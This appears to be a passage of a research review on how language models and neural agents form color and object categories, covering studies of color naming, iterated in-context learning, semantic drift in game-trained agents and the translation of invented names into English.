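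Models may also have memorized color codes. Many web pages contain tables that pair color names with RGB codes, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, controlled for this by rotating the color space, which changes every code but keeps the colors in the same relative positions. They gave GPT-3 some examples, mostly shades of red, and asked it to name other colors. Its top three answers included the right name 34 percent of the time with the true codes, 36 percent with rotated codes, and 13 percent when they assigned names to codes at random.

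*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this result as evidence against the idea that the models use a look-up table. Patel and Pavlick scored leniently, counting "blue" as correct for navy blue, and a model could get that right by copying the nearest example in the prompt. But they found the same pattern, with lower scores, when they required the exact name.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT models name the 330 WCS chips from the hex codes that web pages use for colors. Agreement with English speakers, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rose from 0.39 for GPT-3 to 0.59 for GPT-4. Two separate groups of English speakers agreed with each other at about 0.75. GPT-4 used *turquoise* as its main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people. Its categories can also vary with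 the language of the prompt. When prompted in Russian, it used separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do.

### Thirty-nine models name the chips in English

Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 models from six families: Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2. In each prompt, they gave the model one color chip as an sRGB triple (red, green and blue values between 0 and 1) and asked it for one of 14 English color terms. For example, [0.74, 0.13, 0.20] is a strong red. Models that accept images also named plain colored squares.

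Larger models and those with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, generally came closer to English color naming. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came closest, though neither matched it perfectly. Many other models made fewer distinctions than English speakers do, and many without instruction tuning produced no coherent categories. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fell short despite its size and instruction tuning.

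The largest Olmo 2 model and a small Qwen model that received images produced systems that look more like Mayoruna, a WCS language from the Amazon, than like English. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like color categories even though they fail to reproduce the English ones. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because with 110 languages to choose from, many sensible systems will resemble one of them, as most of Carlsson and colleagues' random systems did.

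The researchers also tested Olmo 2 at different points in its training. Its agreement with English color naming rose only slightly during the main phase, which used up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Agreement then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second phase, whose curated data included examples of following instructions. It seems unlikely that Olmo learned most of what it knows about color in those steps. BERT's vectors reflect color similarity without any instruction tuning, so the second phase may mainly have taught Olmo how to answer the test's questions. If so, a poor score on this test doesn't show that a model lacks color categories.

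Showing the colors as images helped smaller models but not larger ones, and it made some of the larger ones worse.

### Made-up words passed from model to model

A model can do well in the first experiment by repeating what it has read about English color words. The second experiment was meant to rule this out. It uses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Imel and Zaslavsky call their method iterated in-context language learning. Each generation has three steps:

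1. The model receives a prompt that pairs sRGB triples with nonsense words such as *tovo* and *feglu*. The prompt labels the triples "features" and never mentions color. It contains six times as many examples as there are words.
2. The model names all 330 chips, one at a time and in random order, choosing from the allowed words. Each prompt repeats the examples and adds the model's ten most recent answers.
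3. The program draws a random sample of the resulting names, which become the examples for the next generation.

The first generation learned random pairs. For chains with two to six words, these were the same pairs Xu and colleagues gave their first participants. Chains ran for up to 13 generations, as the human chains did. The models never used the words to communicate.

The researchers chose four instruction-tuned models that had done comparatively well in English: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. All four models' color-naming systems became more efficient over the generations and more similar to both the optimal systems and the WCS languages. They came close to the efficiency frontier after about four generations, roughly as fast as the human chains. Gemini's systems were more efficient than the human learners' and closer to the WCS languages.

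Gemini's final systems covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while those of the other three models stayed near the low end. The following table shows how the vocabulary limit affects this result. For each limit, the last column gives the WCS language closest to the final system in one example chain.

| Words allowed | Examples in the prompt | Highest possible complexity (bits) | Language closest to Gemini's system |
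|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.00 | Ejagam |
| 3 | 18 | 1.58 | Wobé |
| 4 | 24 | 2.00 | Mayoruna |
| 5 | 30 | 2.32 | Jicaque |
| 6 | 36 | 2.58 | Paya |
| 14 | 84 | 3.81 | Chiquitano |

As in Carlsson and colleagues' chains, limiting systems to six words kept them from exceeding the human range of complexity. A learner that kept all its words and used them about equally often would cover most of that range. Gemini therefore achieved its result largely by keeping its words, whereas the other models lost some of theirs.

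Imel and Zaslavsky think the other models lose words because they can't make good use of so many examples. They tested whether each model could give the right word for a color already in its prompt. With up to six words, all four models scored about 80 percent or more. With 14 words, only Gemini reached that score, and only occasionally. Four smaller models did much worse in the chains. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with one word for everything and the other with two. Collapse also became more common when the researchers left the recent answers out of the prompt.

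The small networks of Carlsson and colleagues also tended to lose words when they learned without communicating. Gemini showed less of this tendency, but it was tested over far fewer generations. Many of the language models' chains first became more complex and then slowly lost complexity along the frontier, so 13 generations may be too few to show where they would settle.

Some of the gap between the models could also come from how the researchers obtained each model's answers. Google's software forced Gemini to answer with an allowed word, whereas for the other models the researchers had to work from the probability of each allowed word.

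### Checks against simpler explanations

Imel and Zaslavsky used the rotation test to check whether the models had done more than group similar colors. Rotation made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient and less similar to human ones, so Gemini's original hue boundaries were well placed. The results for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were less conclusive, and these models' chains may have moved toward human languages mostly by grouping similar colors.

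The researchers also replaced the language model with a nearest-neighbor learner, which labels each color chip with the word of the closest example. With 14 words, Gemini beat this learner on efficiency and on similarity to both optimal systems and human languages. The open-weight models produced systems that were significantly less similar to human languages than the nearest-neighbor systems.

Gemini's advantage over the nearest-neighbor learner shows that it does more than compare the numbers in its prompt, but doesn't show what else it does. The nearest-neighbor learner measured distance in sRGB, which reflects human perception less well than CIELAB does. A learner that used CIELAB distances might close some of the gap. If it did, Gemini's advantage could come from information about which colors look alike to people, rather than from a special tendency toward efficient words.

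### Recognizing numbers as colors

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficient categories and are not merely imitating their training data. Relabeling English categories can't explain all of the results. For instance, English has no standard way to divide colors into three, so a model limited to three words has to merge categories.

But a model may recognize three numbers between 0 and 1 as a color code even if the prompt calls them features, and it could then use what it has read about colors. Several findings suggest that familiarity with the code matters. In the English experiment, Olmo did better when the researchers added "rgb=" before the numbers. When they replaced sRGB with CIELAB coordinates, the four best models all did much worse at naming the chips.

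Marjieh and colleagues saw the same drop with GPT-4 and attributed it to the many hex codes in the web pages models train on. GPT-4 could still judge from CIELAB coordinates how similar two colors were, so its trouble was with naming them. Imel and Zaslavsky see the failure as a key difference between how models and people represent color. Unfamiliar notation seems a simpler explanation, since few people could name a color from its CIELAB coordinates either.

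A pilot experiment with Carr and colleagues' circles, which differ in size and in the angle of a line inside them, supports the same conclusion. Gemini struggled when the researchers described each circle by two numbers. They suggest this was probably because no text online connects such numbers with anything visible. When they switched to images and allowed four words, the categories became more compact over the generations, and the words came to depend on both size and angle.

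Imel and Zaslavsky present their pilot as early evidence that their findings extend beyond color. The categories are orderly, but they differ from those of people, whose words mostly came to depend on only one of the two features. The pilot shows only four chains, and the researchers have not yet measured the chains' efficiency.

Running the color chains with CIELAB coordinates would help separate recognition of color codes from a general learning bias. Distances in CIELAB match human perception better than distances in sRGB, so a learner that only groups nearby points should produce more human-like categories with CIELAB, while a learner that relies on recognizing color codes should do worse. Imel and Zaslavsky used only sRGB in the chains because they wanted to test the models under ideal conditions.

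### How independent is the evidence?

Even if the models don't recognize the codes, their learning biases come largely from human text. Their expectations about categories may come from the color words of many languages, and perhaps from published research on those words. Xu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because their participants all spoke English.

The models that kept several color words in use had also named colors comparatively well in English. This could be because they drew on knowledge of human color naming, or because they were simply better learners. Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge that the origin of the bias is unclear.

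Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether human-like color words can arise without human language. Small networks that start from random weights provide better evidence. The experiment does show that a capable language model can carry human-like color categories over to words it has never seen. Its examples also came equally from all chips, whereas the examples in Carlsson and colleagues' chains followed a need distribution inferred from human naming.

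### A different measure and a less favorable conclusion

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) also compares how people and language models trade off compression against meaning, but concludes that the two differ fundamentally. It argues that models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep categories that are less efficient but more useful for flexible thinking.

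They studied categories of things, such as birds and furniture, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For more than 40 models, they took the internal vector for each item and sorted the vectors into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together. They then scored the human categories and the clusters with

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

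Here $X$ is the item, $C$ is its category, $e_i$ is the item's vector and $\bar e_c$ is the center of category $c$. The first term is complexity, much as in the information bottleneck (IB), and the second measures how spread out each category is. Lower scores are better, and with $\beta = 1$ the models' clusters always scored better than the human categories.

Shani and colleagues' measure differs from Imel and Zaslavsky's mainly in the space used to judge similarity. Imel and Zaslavsky use CIELAB, a model of human perception, for both people and models, while Shani and colleagues use each model's own vectors for both, which puts the human categories at a disadvantage.

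Suppose a model places five animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4, trout at 5 and salmon at 6. People group the penguin with the birds, but k-means groups it with the fish. Now suppose that people's sense of similarity puts the penguin at 2 and the other four animals where the model puts them.

| Grouping | Score in the model's space | Score in the human space |
|---|---|---|
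| Robin, sparrow and penguin; trout and salmon | 2.80 | **1.47** |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin, trout and salmon | **1.47** | 2.80 |

Each grouping scores better in the space it came from. K-means reduces the same spread that the score penalizes, so its clusters will almost certainly score better than human categories in the model's space. The result shows that the model's vectors don't match human categories perfectly, but it can't show that human categories are inefficient for people.

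IB accuracy is measured in bits, so $\beta$ has the same meaning for every naming system, but spread depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every coordinate quadruples spread and leaves complexity unchanged, so a $\beta$ of 1 can weigh the two differently in each model unless researchers put the vectors on a common scale. The categories also have different sources, since Imel and Zaslavsky's models chose the words themselves, while Shani and colleagues produced their clusters by applying an algorithm to the models' vectors.

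The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. In both, models are more efficient than people by the study's own measure. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a loss of nuance, and Imel and Zaslavsky as a sign that models and people follow the same principle. Efficiency alone supports neither interpretation, since many of Carlsson and colleagues' random color systems were also more efficient than human languages.

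Shani and colleagues' results on typicality are better evidence of a difference, because they don't depend on k-means. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's vectors reflected this, the vector for *robin* should be closer to the vector for *bird* than the vector for *penguin* is. For most of the models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. But a model's vectors may not reflect everything it can express in words, and this test did not ask the models which birds are typical.

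The clusters matched human categories better than chance. Shani and colleagues report an average agreement of about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But none of their detailed scores for that layer is above 0.29, so it is unclear how close the match is.

### Newer models

The language models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. If the weaker models lost words because they couldn't use enough examples, newer ones should keep more words. Newer models may also be better at recognizing color codes, which would make it even more important to disguise the numbers.

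*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) tested 162 models that link images with text but don't hold conversations. It had the models match 100 words to the 480 colors on a game board and compared their choices with those of more than 300 people. The models did best on words for concrete things such as foods and plants. They often went wrong on abstract words and references to popular culture, in many cases by defaulting to blue. Models trained on carefully selected data made fewer severe errors than those trained on larger, unfiltered collections. The experiment tests which colors a model associates with existing words, so it can't show how the model would divide up the colors with new words.

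## Agents that start from English color words and drift

Unlike agents that start from random weights, a network that has already learned English color words can begin to use them with different meanings if further training rewards only success at a task. Researchers call this semantic drift.

Researchers observed language drift before they studied it with colors. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes it in agents that had learned natural language and then trained on a translation game. Rewarding the agents for fluent text reduced the drift somewhat, but words still changed meaning. Lu, Singhal and colleagues had more success in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). They repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate samples of the copy's language.

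Color makes drift easier to measure, because the meaning of a color word is a region of the CIELAB color space. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) taught small networks English color words from games played by humans, then let the networks play on their own. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026), they tried two remedies for the resulting drift.

### Learning English from human games

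The human data come from Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *Colors in Context*, who paired people online. Both players saw three color patches. The speaker knew which one was the target and typed a message, and the listener clicked on a patch. There were three kinds of context:

- **Far:** all three colors differ by more than 20 units on a scale of perceived color difference. Listeners were right 97 percent of the time.
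- **Split:** one distractor is within 20 units of the target and the other is farther away. Listeners were right 90 percent of the time.
- **Close:** all three colors are within 20 units of each other. Listeners were right 83 percent of the time.

Gualdoni and Boleda (2024), in *Why do objects have many names?*, kept only the rounds that people had solved with a single word. Zhang and colleagues used 15,434 of these: 9,309 far, 3,886 split and 2,239 close. Monroe and colleagues had used the three kinds about equally often, but people usually need several words in a close context, so close rounds, the hardest kind, are scarce in the single-word data.

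Training has two phases. In the first, the speaker sees the three colors and learns to produce the word a person used, while the listener learns to pick the target from that word. In the second, the two networks play together on newly generated colors and learn by REINFORCE. The reward rises with the probability the listener assigns to the target. The speaker still chooses from its English vocabulary, but the reward doesn't depend on what the words mean in English.

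### Measuring how far a word has moved

Gualdoni and Boleda measure the informativeness of a word by how tightly its colors cluster:

$$I_w=\frac{100}{S_w}$$

Here $S_w$ is the average CIELAB distance between two colors that speakers call $w$. In the human data, *magenta* scores 2.93 and *purple* 2.30, so two colors called *magenta* are about 34 units apart on average and two called *purple* about 43. This score is different from the accuracy that some papers call informativeness.

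Semantic drift compares the center of each word's colors, $\bar x_w$, between agents and people:

$$D=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\lVert \bar x_w^{\text{agent}}-\bar x_w^{\text{human}}\rVert$$

$W$ is the set of words the agent uses. For a sense of scale, Gualdoni and Boleda show a magenta chip 17 units from a purple one, and a purple chip 54 units from a green one.

Zhang and colleagues also measure convexity with the convex-hull score that Carlsson and colleagues use, but weight every word equally in the average, so a rare word counts as much as *green*.

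### What the game does to the words

The table gives averages over ten runs for the main conditions in the 2026 study. In one of the remedies, the researchers repeat the examples of rare words until each word has at least the number given as "minimum examples".

| Training | Minimum examples | Successful rounds | Words used | Informativeness | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | None | 87% | 13.6 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
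| English only | 200 | 87% | 35.9 | 3.36 | 0.42 | 12.2 |
| Game, 1 listener | None | 94% | 31.8 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Game, 1 listener | 200 | 94% | 42.6 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| Game, 5 listeners | 100 | 93% | 31.4 | 2.49 | 0.30 | 37.4 |
| Game, 30 listeners | None | 92% | 21.7 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Game, 30 listeners | 100 | 92% | 29.7 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| Game, 30 listeners | 200 | 93% | 37.2 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
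| People | – | 100% | 49 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

People score 100 percent because the data include only rounds they solved.

With one listener and no remedy, the game raises success from 87 to 94 percent. Convexity falls from 0.60 to 0.24 as familiar words come to cover scattered patches of color. Drift rises from 10.3 to 39.7, which is more than twice the distance between the magenta and purple chips. The 2025 study, which generated its colors slightly differently, found a similar rise in drift, from 20.3 to 47.3.

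In one example from the 2025 study, a person called a chip *green* in an easy context, where the distractors were very different, and *sage* in a hard one, where they were also green. After learning English, an agent called the chip *green* in the easy context and *olive* in the hard one. After the game, it still said *green* in the easy context but said *purple* in the hard one. It also used *purple* for a purple chip. A second agent kept using *red* for a red chip in an easy context but also began using it for a purple chip among similar colors.

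In these examples, the words stay close to English in easy contexts and change in hard ones. That may be partly because these agents had played only in hard contexts. Still, someone who tested such an agent only in easy contexts would conclude that it spoke good English.

### Why the categories scatter

This works because the listener only has to choose among three visible colors. If all three are greens, the speaker can use *purple* for one of them, since there is no real purple to pick. The speaker sees the distractors too, so it can use *purple* for a purple in one round and for a green in the next. In the game of Chaabouni and colleagues, the speaker named the target without seeing the distractor, so a word shared by two distant colors would fail whenever they appeared together.

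In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues also trained some speakers that never saw the distractors, and the results support this explanation. After the game, these speakers had an informativeness of 5.28, nearly twice the human value, which means that each word covered a compact patch of color. Speakers that saw the distractors ended at 2.60, and the colors covered by each word were much more spread out. Drift was about the same in both groups, at 46.2 and 47.3. Seeing the distractors seems to scatter a word's colors, while training on game success moves words away from English in both cases.

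The contexts that agents practice on also affect word meanings. In one example, *pink* covered a broad region of color space after agents trained only on far contexts, but a narrow region after they trained only on close contexts.

### How much of the drift comes from the game?

The rise from 10.3 to 39.7 overstates the effect of the game, because the two averages cover different words. The speaker used about 14 words after learning English and about 32 after the game. Many of the added words were probably rare ones that it had barely learned, so they may never have had their English meanings.

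The runs with at least 200 examples per word give a fairer comparison because the speaker's vocabulary changed little, from about 36 words before the game to about 43 afterward. The game still more than doubled drift, from 12.2 to 27.1, but the increase was about 15 units instead of 29. Convexity fell from 0.42 to 0.20.

### More examples of rare words

In the human data, the most common word appears 2,585 times and the average word 328 times. Repeating the examples of rare words, which the researchers call upsampling, changes the agents' training on English but not the game.

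With one listener, raising the minimum from none to 200 reduces drift from 39.7 to 27.1 and brings vocabulary size and informativeness closer to the human values. It doesn't make the categories more convex. A larger vocabulary divides color space more finely, which Zhang and colleagues suggest makes convexity harder to maintain.

Upsampling helps the agents learn English color words better before the game, but nothing keeps their usage close to English once the game begins. Each run has the same amount of game training, so the studies don't show whether drift would continue with longer play.

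### More listeners

Zhang and colleagues also had one speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners, reasoning that private conventions would be harder to establish with many partners. Each listener had learned English separately. The speaker played with them one after another, splitting the same total amount of training equally among them however many there were.

Without upsampling, going from 1 to 30 listeners raises convexity from 0.24 to 0.31. The vocabulary also shrinks from 32 words to 22, which could explain part of the gain, because a language with fewer words has fewer overlapping categories, and one with a single word would be perfectly convex. But more listeners seem to help even when vocabulary size is similar. Among the conditions with 30 to 32 words, convexity is 0.24 with 1 listener, 0.30 with 5 and 0.37 with 30, although the 1-listener condition had no upsampling.

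Drift rises too, from 39.7 to 49.2, the highest value in the study. This is surprising because every new listener already knows English, which should reward a speaker for using English words normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that communicating with a group favors conventions that are consistent but not necessarily human-like. The design may also contribute, since the speaker never has to be understood by all the listeners at once, and each listener can adapt to the speaker's altered words during its turn.

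Adding listeners greatly increases drift only when the speaker has had little practice with rare words. With at least 200 examples per word, drift is 27.1 with 1 listener and 27.7 with 30.

### Which agents are most human-like?

Which agents most resemble people depends on the measure. Agents with 30 listeners and no upsampling come closest in convexity (0.31, against 0.32 for people), and their words have drifted furthest from English. Agents with one listener and heavy upsampling come closest in vocabulary size and informativeness, but their convexity is the lowest in the study. Agents that never played the game drift least and also match people best in how much they adapt to context. These agents and people both use words about 0.4 points less informative when the nearest distractor is 50 units farther away. After agents play the game with one listener, this drop is only half as large.

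Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with a minimum of 100 examples the best overall balance, though that condition is not the closest to people on any measure in the table. The agents with one listener and a minimum of 200 examples are closer to people in vocabulary size and informativeness and have drifted less, so the researchers' choice depends on giving convexity a lot of weight.

Agents' color words can be convex and also stay close to English. Agents with 5 listeners and a minimum of 100 examples have a convexity of 0.30, almost as close to the human value, and a drift of 37.4. But convexity doesn't measure whether words keep their English meanings, since *purple* would also score well if it came to cover a compact region of greens.

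Matching the human convexity score may also be weak evidence that the agents' vocabularies resemble human ones. The human score of 0.32 is low, given that convexity is a supposed universal of human color words. People probably score low because their words overlap. They call a chip *purple* in one context and *magenta* in another, and every chip called *magenta* inside the convex hull of *purple* lowers the score for *purple*. They also use words such as *bright* and *dark*, which Gualdoni and Boleda found to cover colors far apart in the space. The agents could instead get a similar score because the colors each word covers are scattered.

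### Do people do the same thing?

Zhang and colleagues compare the agents' private meanings to conceptual pacts, temporary agreements between two people about what to call something. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes how these pacts form. A speaker might first call an abstract figure "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and a few rounds later just "martini", which someone who missed the start of the conversation often can't understand.

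The agents resemble people in that an outsider who knows only English would misunderstand them, but they differ in what happens when they change partners. Hawkins and colleagues had 92 people play in groups of four, with each person describing figures to the other three in turn. Messages became longer again whenever the partner changed, but the first descriptions given to each new partner grew shorter as people came to expect the group to share their terms. Hawkins and colleagues explain this with a model in which people keep what they know about one partner separate from what they expect of the whole community.

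Zhang and colleagues' speaker uses a single set of weights for every listener, so when the game changes how it uses *purple*, the speaker has no separate record of ordinary English to return to with a stranger. The human shorthand also keeps a link to its origin, because the figure looks a little like a martini glass, whereas nothing about a sage-green chip suggests *purple*.

Drift increased with 30 listeners, which is another reason to doubt that pacts, or private agreements with one partner, fully explain it. If they did, more partners should have brought the words closer to English.

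### Why familiar words can mislead

Readers can misread a drifted English word without noticing, because they will assume its usual meaning, whereas they know an arbitrary symbol needs decoding. The agents' success rate doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rises while the meanings change.

Looking inside the network may not help much to detect drift. Zhang and colleagues plotted one speaker's internal vectors for its color words before and after the game. Many had moved noticeably, but the overall layout was largely intact, with *aqua*, *turquoise* and *cyan* still near one another between the blues and greens. An inspector could mistakenly conclude that the words had kept their meanings. Comparing words with the colors they name is more reliable, but the comparison needs to include hard contexts.

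Researchers can make this comparison here because they know which color the speaker meant. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that the reasoning text of large language models can also drift when training rewards only correct answers, but the comparison is harder to make there.

Drift also doesn't directly measure how often a person would misunderstand. It tracks only the center of each word's colors, so a word whose range widened equally in opposite directions would show no drift. A more direct test would pair the retrained speaker with people, or with a listener that had learned English but never played the game. If that listener did much worse than the speaker's usual partner, the difference would show how much the speaker and its partner had relied on meanings that English speakers don't share.

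## Mapping invented names for photographed objects to English

An invented symbol obviously needs translating, which is less obvious for an English word whose meaning has drifted. Researchers can check which region of the color space CIELAB an invented color word covers, but most of what people talk about has no comparable space. To study this harder case, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had agents invent names for objects in photographs, then tested whether a simple mathematical map could connect those names to English words.

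### Photographs with many names

*Object Naming in Language and Vision* (Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda, 2020) introduced the dataset, ManyNames. It has about 25,000 photographs, each with one object marked by a box, and about 36 English responses per object. The objects include people, animals, food, clothing and vehicles.

People often disagree about what to call an object, and each one in ManyNames received 5.7 different names on average. For one photograph of a cake, 53 percent of the responses were *cake*, 19 percent *food*, 8 percent *bread* and 6 percent *dessert*. ManyNames therefore provides naming probabilities for each photograph, much as the World Color Survey does for each color chip.

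Tucker and colleagues sorted the photographs by their most common name. They chose 20 percent of the 442 names at random, or about 88, and trained the agents on the photographs sorted under those names. For the test, they kept only photographs that nobody had called by any of the training names. If *duck* was a training name, a photograph that most people called *bird* and a few called *duck* could not be in the test.

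The agents used the same kind of quantized channel and the same three-part training objective as in the color game. A vision network already trained on other photographs turned each image into 512 numbers. The speaker received a noisy version of the target's numbers and sent a token, and the listener chose between two photographs.

During training, the two photographs always showed objects with different common names, so the agents could win every round with one token per name. The accuracy term also rewarded the speaker for conveying finer details. The researchers varied the weight on accuracy and trained five pairs of agents at each setting.

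### Accuracy helps with unfamiliar objects

Agents with a higher weight on accuracy did better with new kinds of object, although for some types of agent the gain leveled off. Success depended closely on how informative the code became. Types of agent with equally informative codes did about equally well, and some types did worse because they never developed a highly informative code.

This makes sense because a code that only has to separate the training categories can ignore many features of the objects. A speaker could tell dogs from donuts using one feature, but a description that also covers legs and fur will help when the speaker first sees a sheep. In one pair trained with a high weight on accuracy, the token for photographs of sheep lay near the tokens for dogs and horses. With a low weight, many tokens were associated mostly with shirts.

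Tucker and colleagues also let some agents send several tokens at once. With four tokens, agents picked the right photograph out of 32 about 60 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for random guessing. That was more than three times the success rate of agents with one-hot symbols. However, the researchers found that these richer codes were less human-like.

The objects in the test were new to the agents but probably not to the vision network, which had learned to classify photographs by the objects in them. If the network already represented sheep as similar to horses, the agents only had to preserve that similarity. The experiment shows that pressure for accuracy helps a code extend to new categories when the agents' vision network already represents them.

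### Putting an English speaker in the game

The first measure of translatability, which Tucker and colleagues call functional alignment, replaces the trained speaker with a simulated speaker of English. It works as follows:

1. The trained speaker produces tokens for a set of photographs. For each photograph, the program also draws one of the names that people gave.
2. The program looks up each English name in GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 in which words used in similar contexts tend to lie close together.
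3. It fits a linear map between the agents' token vectors and the English word vectors.
4. In a new game, the program draws an English name for the target, and the map converts that name's vector into the agents' space.
5. The listener, which has never trained on English, uses the converted vector to choose a photograph.

A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, but it can't bend it. A map of any form could memorize a separate translation for every word, so its success would show little about the code. Even a linear map has much of this freedom when vectors have many dimensions. With 100 dimensions, for example, it can generally send 100 words to any positions. Success is therefore most convincing for words that weren't used to fit the map.

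The mixed teams did better as the agents' code became more informative, but success largely leveled off once the code was about as informative as the English names. Tucker and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the English speaker. A listener may be able to distinguish many kinds of dog, but it can't determine from the word *dog* which kind the speaker means.

Their earlier workshop paper, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (2022), reported the same pattern in terms of complexity. Mixed teams improved only until the agents' code was as complex as English.

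### Comparing distances in the two spaces

The second measure, relative representation alignment, doesn't require fitting a map, so it avoids the problem of memorized translations. The program samples 100 photographs and draws an English name for each. It then computes the distance between every pair of photographs twice, once using the agents' tokens and once using the English word vectors. The measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over ten samples. It is high if photographs with similar tokens also have similar English names.

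The correlation was near zero for codes that conveyed little. In agents with a quantized channel and a complexity penalty, it rose as the code became more informative, peaked when the code was as informative as English names, and fell beyond that point. Other types of agent had lower correlations.

Extra detail can lower the correlation. For example, suppose there are photographs of two dogs, a horse and a car, and each vector is a position on a line.

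| Vectors | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Horse | Car | Correlation with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English names | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | – |
| Coarse code, one token for all animals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Code with the same distinctions as English | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | **1.00** |
| Finer code, separate tokens for the two dogs | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.71 |

In the finer code, the second dog is closer to the horse than to the first dog, perhaps because it and the horse are both standing in a field. The English names don't reflect the field, so distances in the code no longer correlate with distances between the names.

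Yet the finer code still conveys everything the English names do, because each of its four tokens has one correct English name. A falling correlation shows only that the code's layout is becoming less like that of English, not that its tokens can't be translated. This may also be why success through the linear map levels off without falling, since the map only has to put the word *dog* somewhere that leads the listener to a dog.

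Like gNID, the correlation penalizes a code for distinctions that the human language doesn't make. The peak still indicates how informative a code should be if a designer wants it organized like English.

### What these tests leave out

The mixed game translates English words into the agents' code. Reading the agents' messages requires translating in the other direction, which loses information when the code makes distinctions that single English words don't. If agents have one token for a dog on grass and another for a dog on a sofa, translating both as *dog* loses the difference. The mixed game can't reveal this loss, because its messages start as English words and never contained the extra detail. Its success rate could therefore stay level even as the agents' code expresses more that single English words don't capture.

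Fitting the map also requires examples that pair the agents' token for a photograph with an English name for it. In their 2022 workshop paper on human–agent communication, Tucker and colleagues trained agents only with each other, but suggested that robots could learn to communicate with a particular human partner from a small amount of supervised data. The map for ManyNames is a step toward this. But it works only where someone can collect such pairs, and people can't supply the English name if they don't know what the speaker is describing.

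No person took part in the games. The simulated speaker draws from the recorded names at random and doesn't know which other photograph the listener sees. People adapt to context and might say *beagle* to pick out one of two dogs, so real speakers could do better than the simulated one. They could also learn from a listener's mistakes.

GloVe vectors capture the meanings of English words imperfectly. Each word has only one vector, so *bat* has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to baseball equipment. Words that appear in similar contexts also tend to have similar vectors, even when they refer to things that look different. Some of the mismatch between the two spaces may come from these limitations rather than from the agents.

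Each message names a single object, so the results don't cover statements about what an object is doing, how it relates to other objects, or what is absent from the scene.

### Learning names from objects in the same photograph

In a 2024 study, Gualdoni and colleagues addressed one of these gaps by giving the agents a realistic context. The target and the distractor came from the same photograph, such as two baseball players on the same field. Object-detection software identified candidate distractors, and the researchers chose the one that looked most like the object marked in ManyNames. Both agents saw both objects during training, but only the speaker knew which was the target.

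After training, the researchers hid the distractor and had the speaker name each object on its own. People had done the same task for ManyNames, so the researchers could compare the agents' names directly with the English ones. They used NID, the older version of gNID, where lower scores mean a closer match.

They trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights on utility, accuracy and complexity. The table compares the setting closest to English with three that each used only one of these terms. The last two columns give the absolute difference from English, which has a complexity of about 5 bits on these photographs.

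| Training objective | NID from English | Successful rounds | Difference in complexity (bits) | Difference in vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.84 | **95%** | 1.76 | 559 |
| Accuracy only | 0.60 | 83% | 2.80 | 1,687 |
| Low complexity only | 0.99 | 58% | 5.21 | 381 |
| Closest to English | **0.55** | 72% | **1.48** | **22** |

Agents trained only on utility played the game best, but the names they invented had little in common with English ones. Zhang and colleagues' color agents also developed words with scattered meanings when the speaker could see the distractors. The accuracy term discourages this because the listener has to reconstruct the target from the word alone.

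The setting closest to English gave accuracy a weight of 0.98, complexity 0.015 and utility 0.005. The three terms use different units, so these weights don't directly show how much each one matters. But training on accuracy alone already lowers the NID to 0.60, which supports the researchers' view that accuracy is the main influence. Agents trained this way used well over a thousand more words than English speakers did, and adding the complexity penalty removes most of that surplus.

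The setting that produces the most human-like names sacrifices some success in the game. Gualdoni and colleagues describe these agents as highly competent, but they win only 72 percent of rounds, compared with 58 percent for agents that use one word for everything. The researchers point out that people limited to single words don't succeed every time at such tasks either. That is a fair defense of the agents as a model of people, but a designer who needs reliable teamwork would have to accept less human-like names or allow longer messages.

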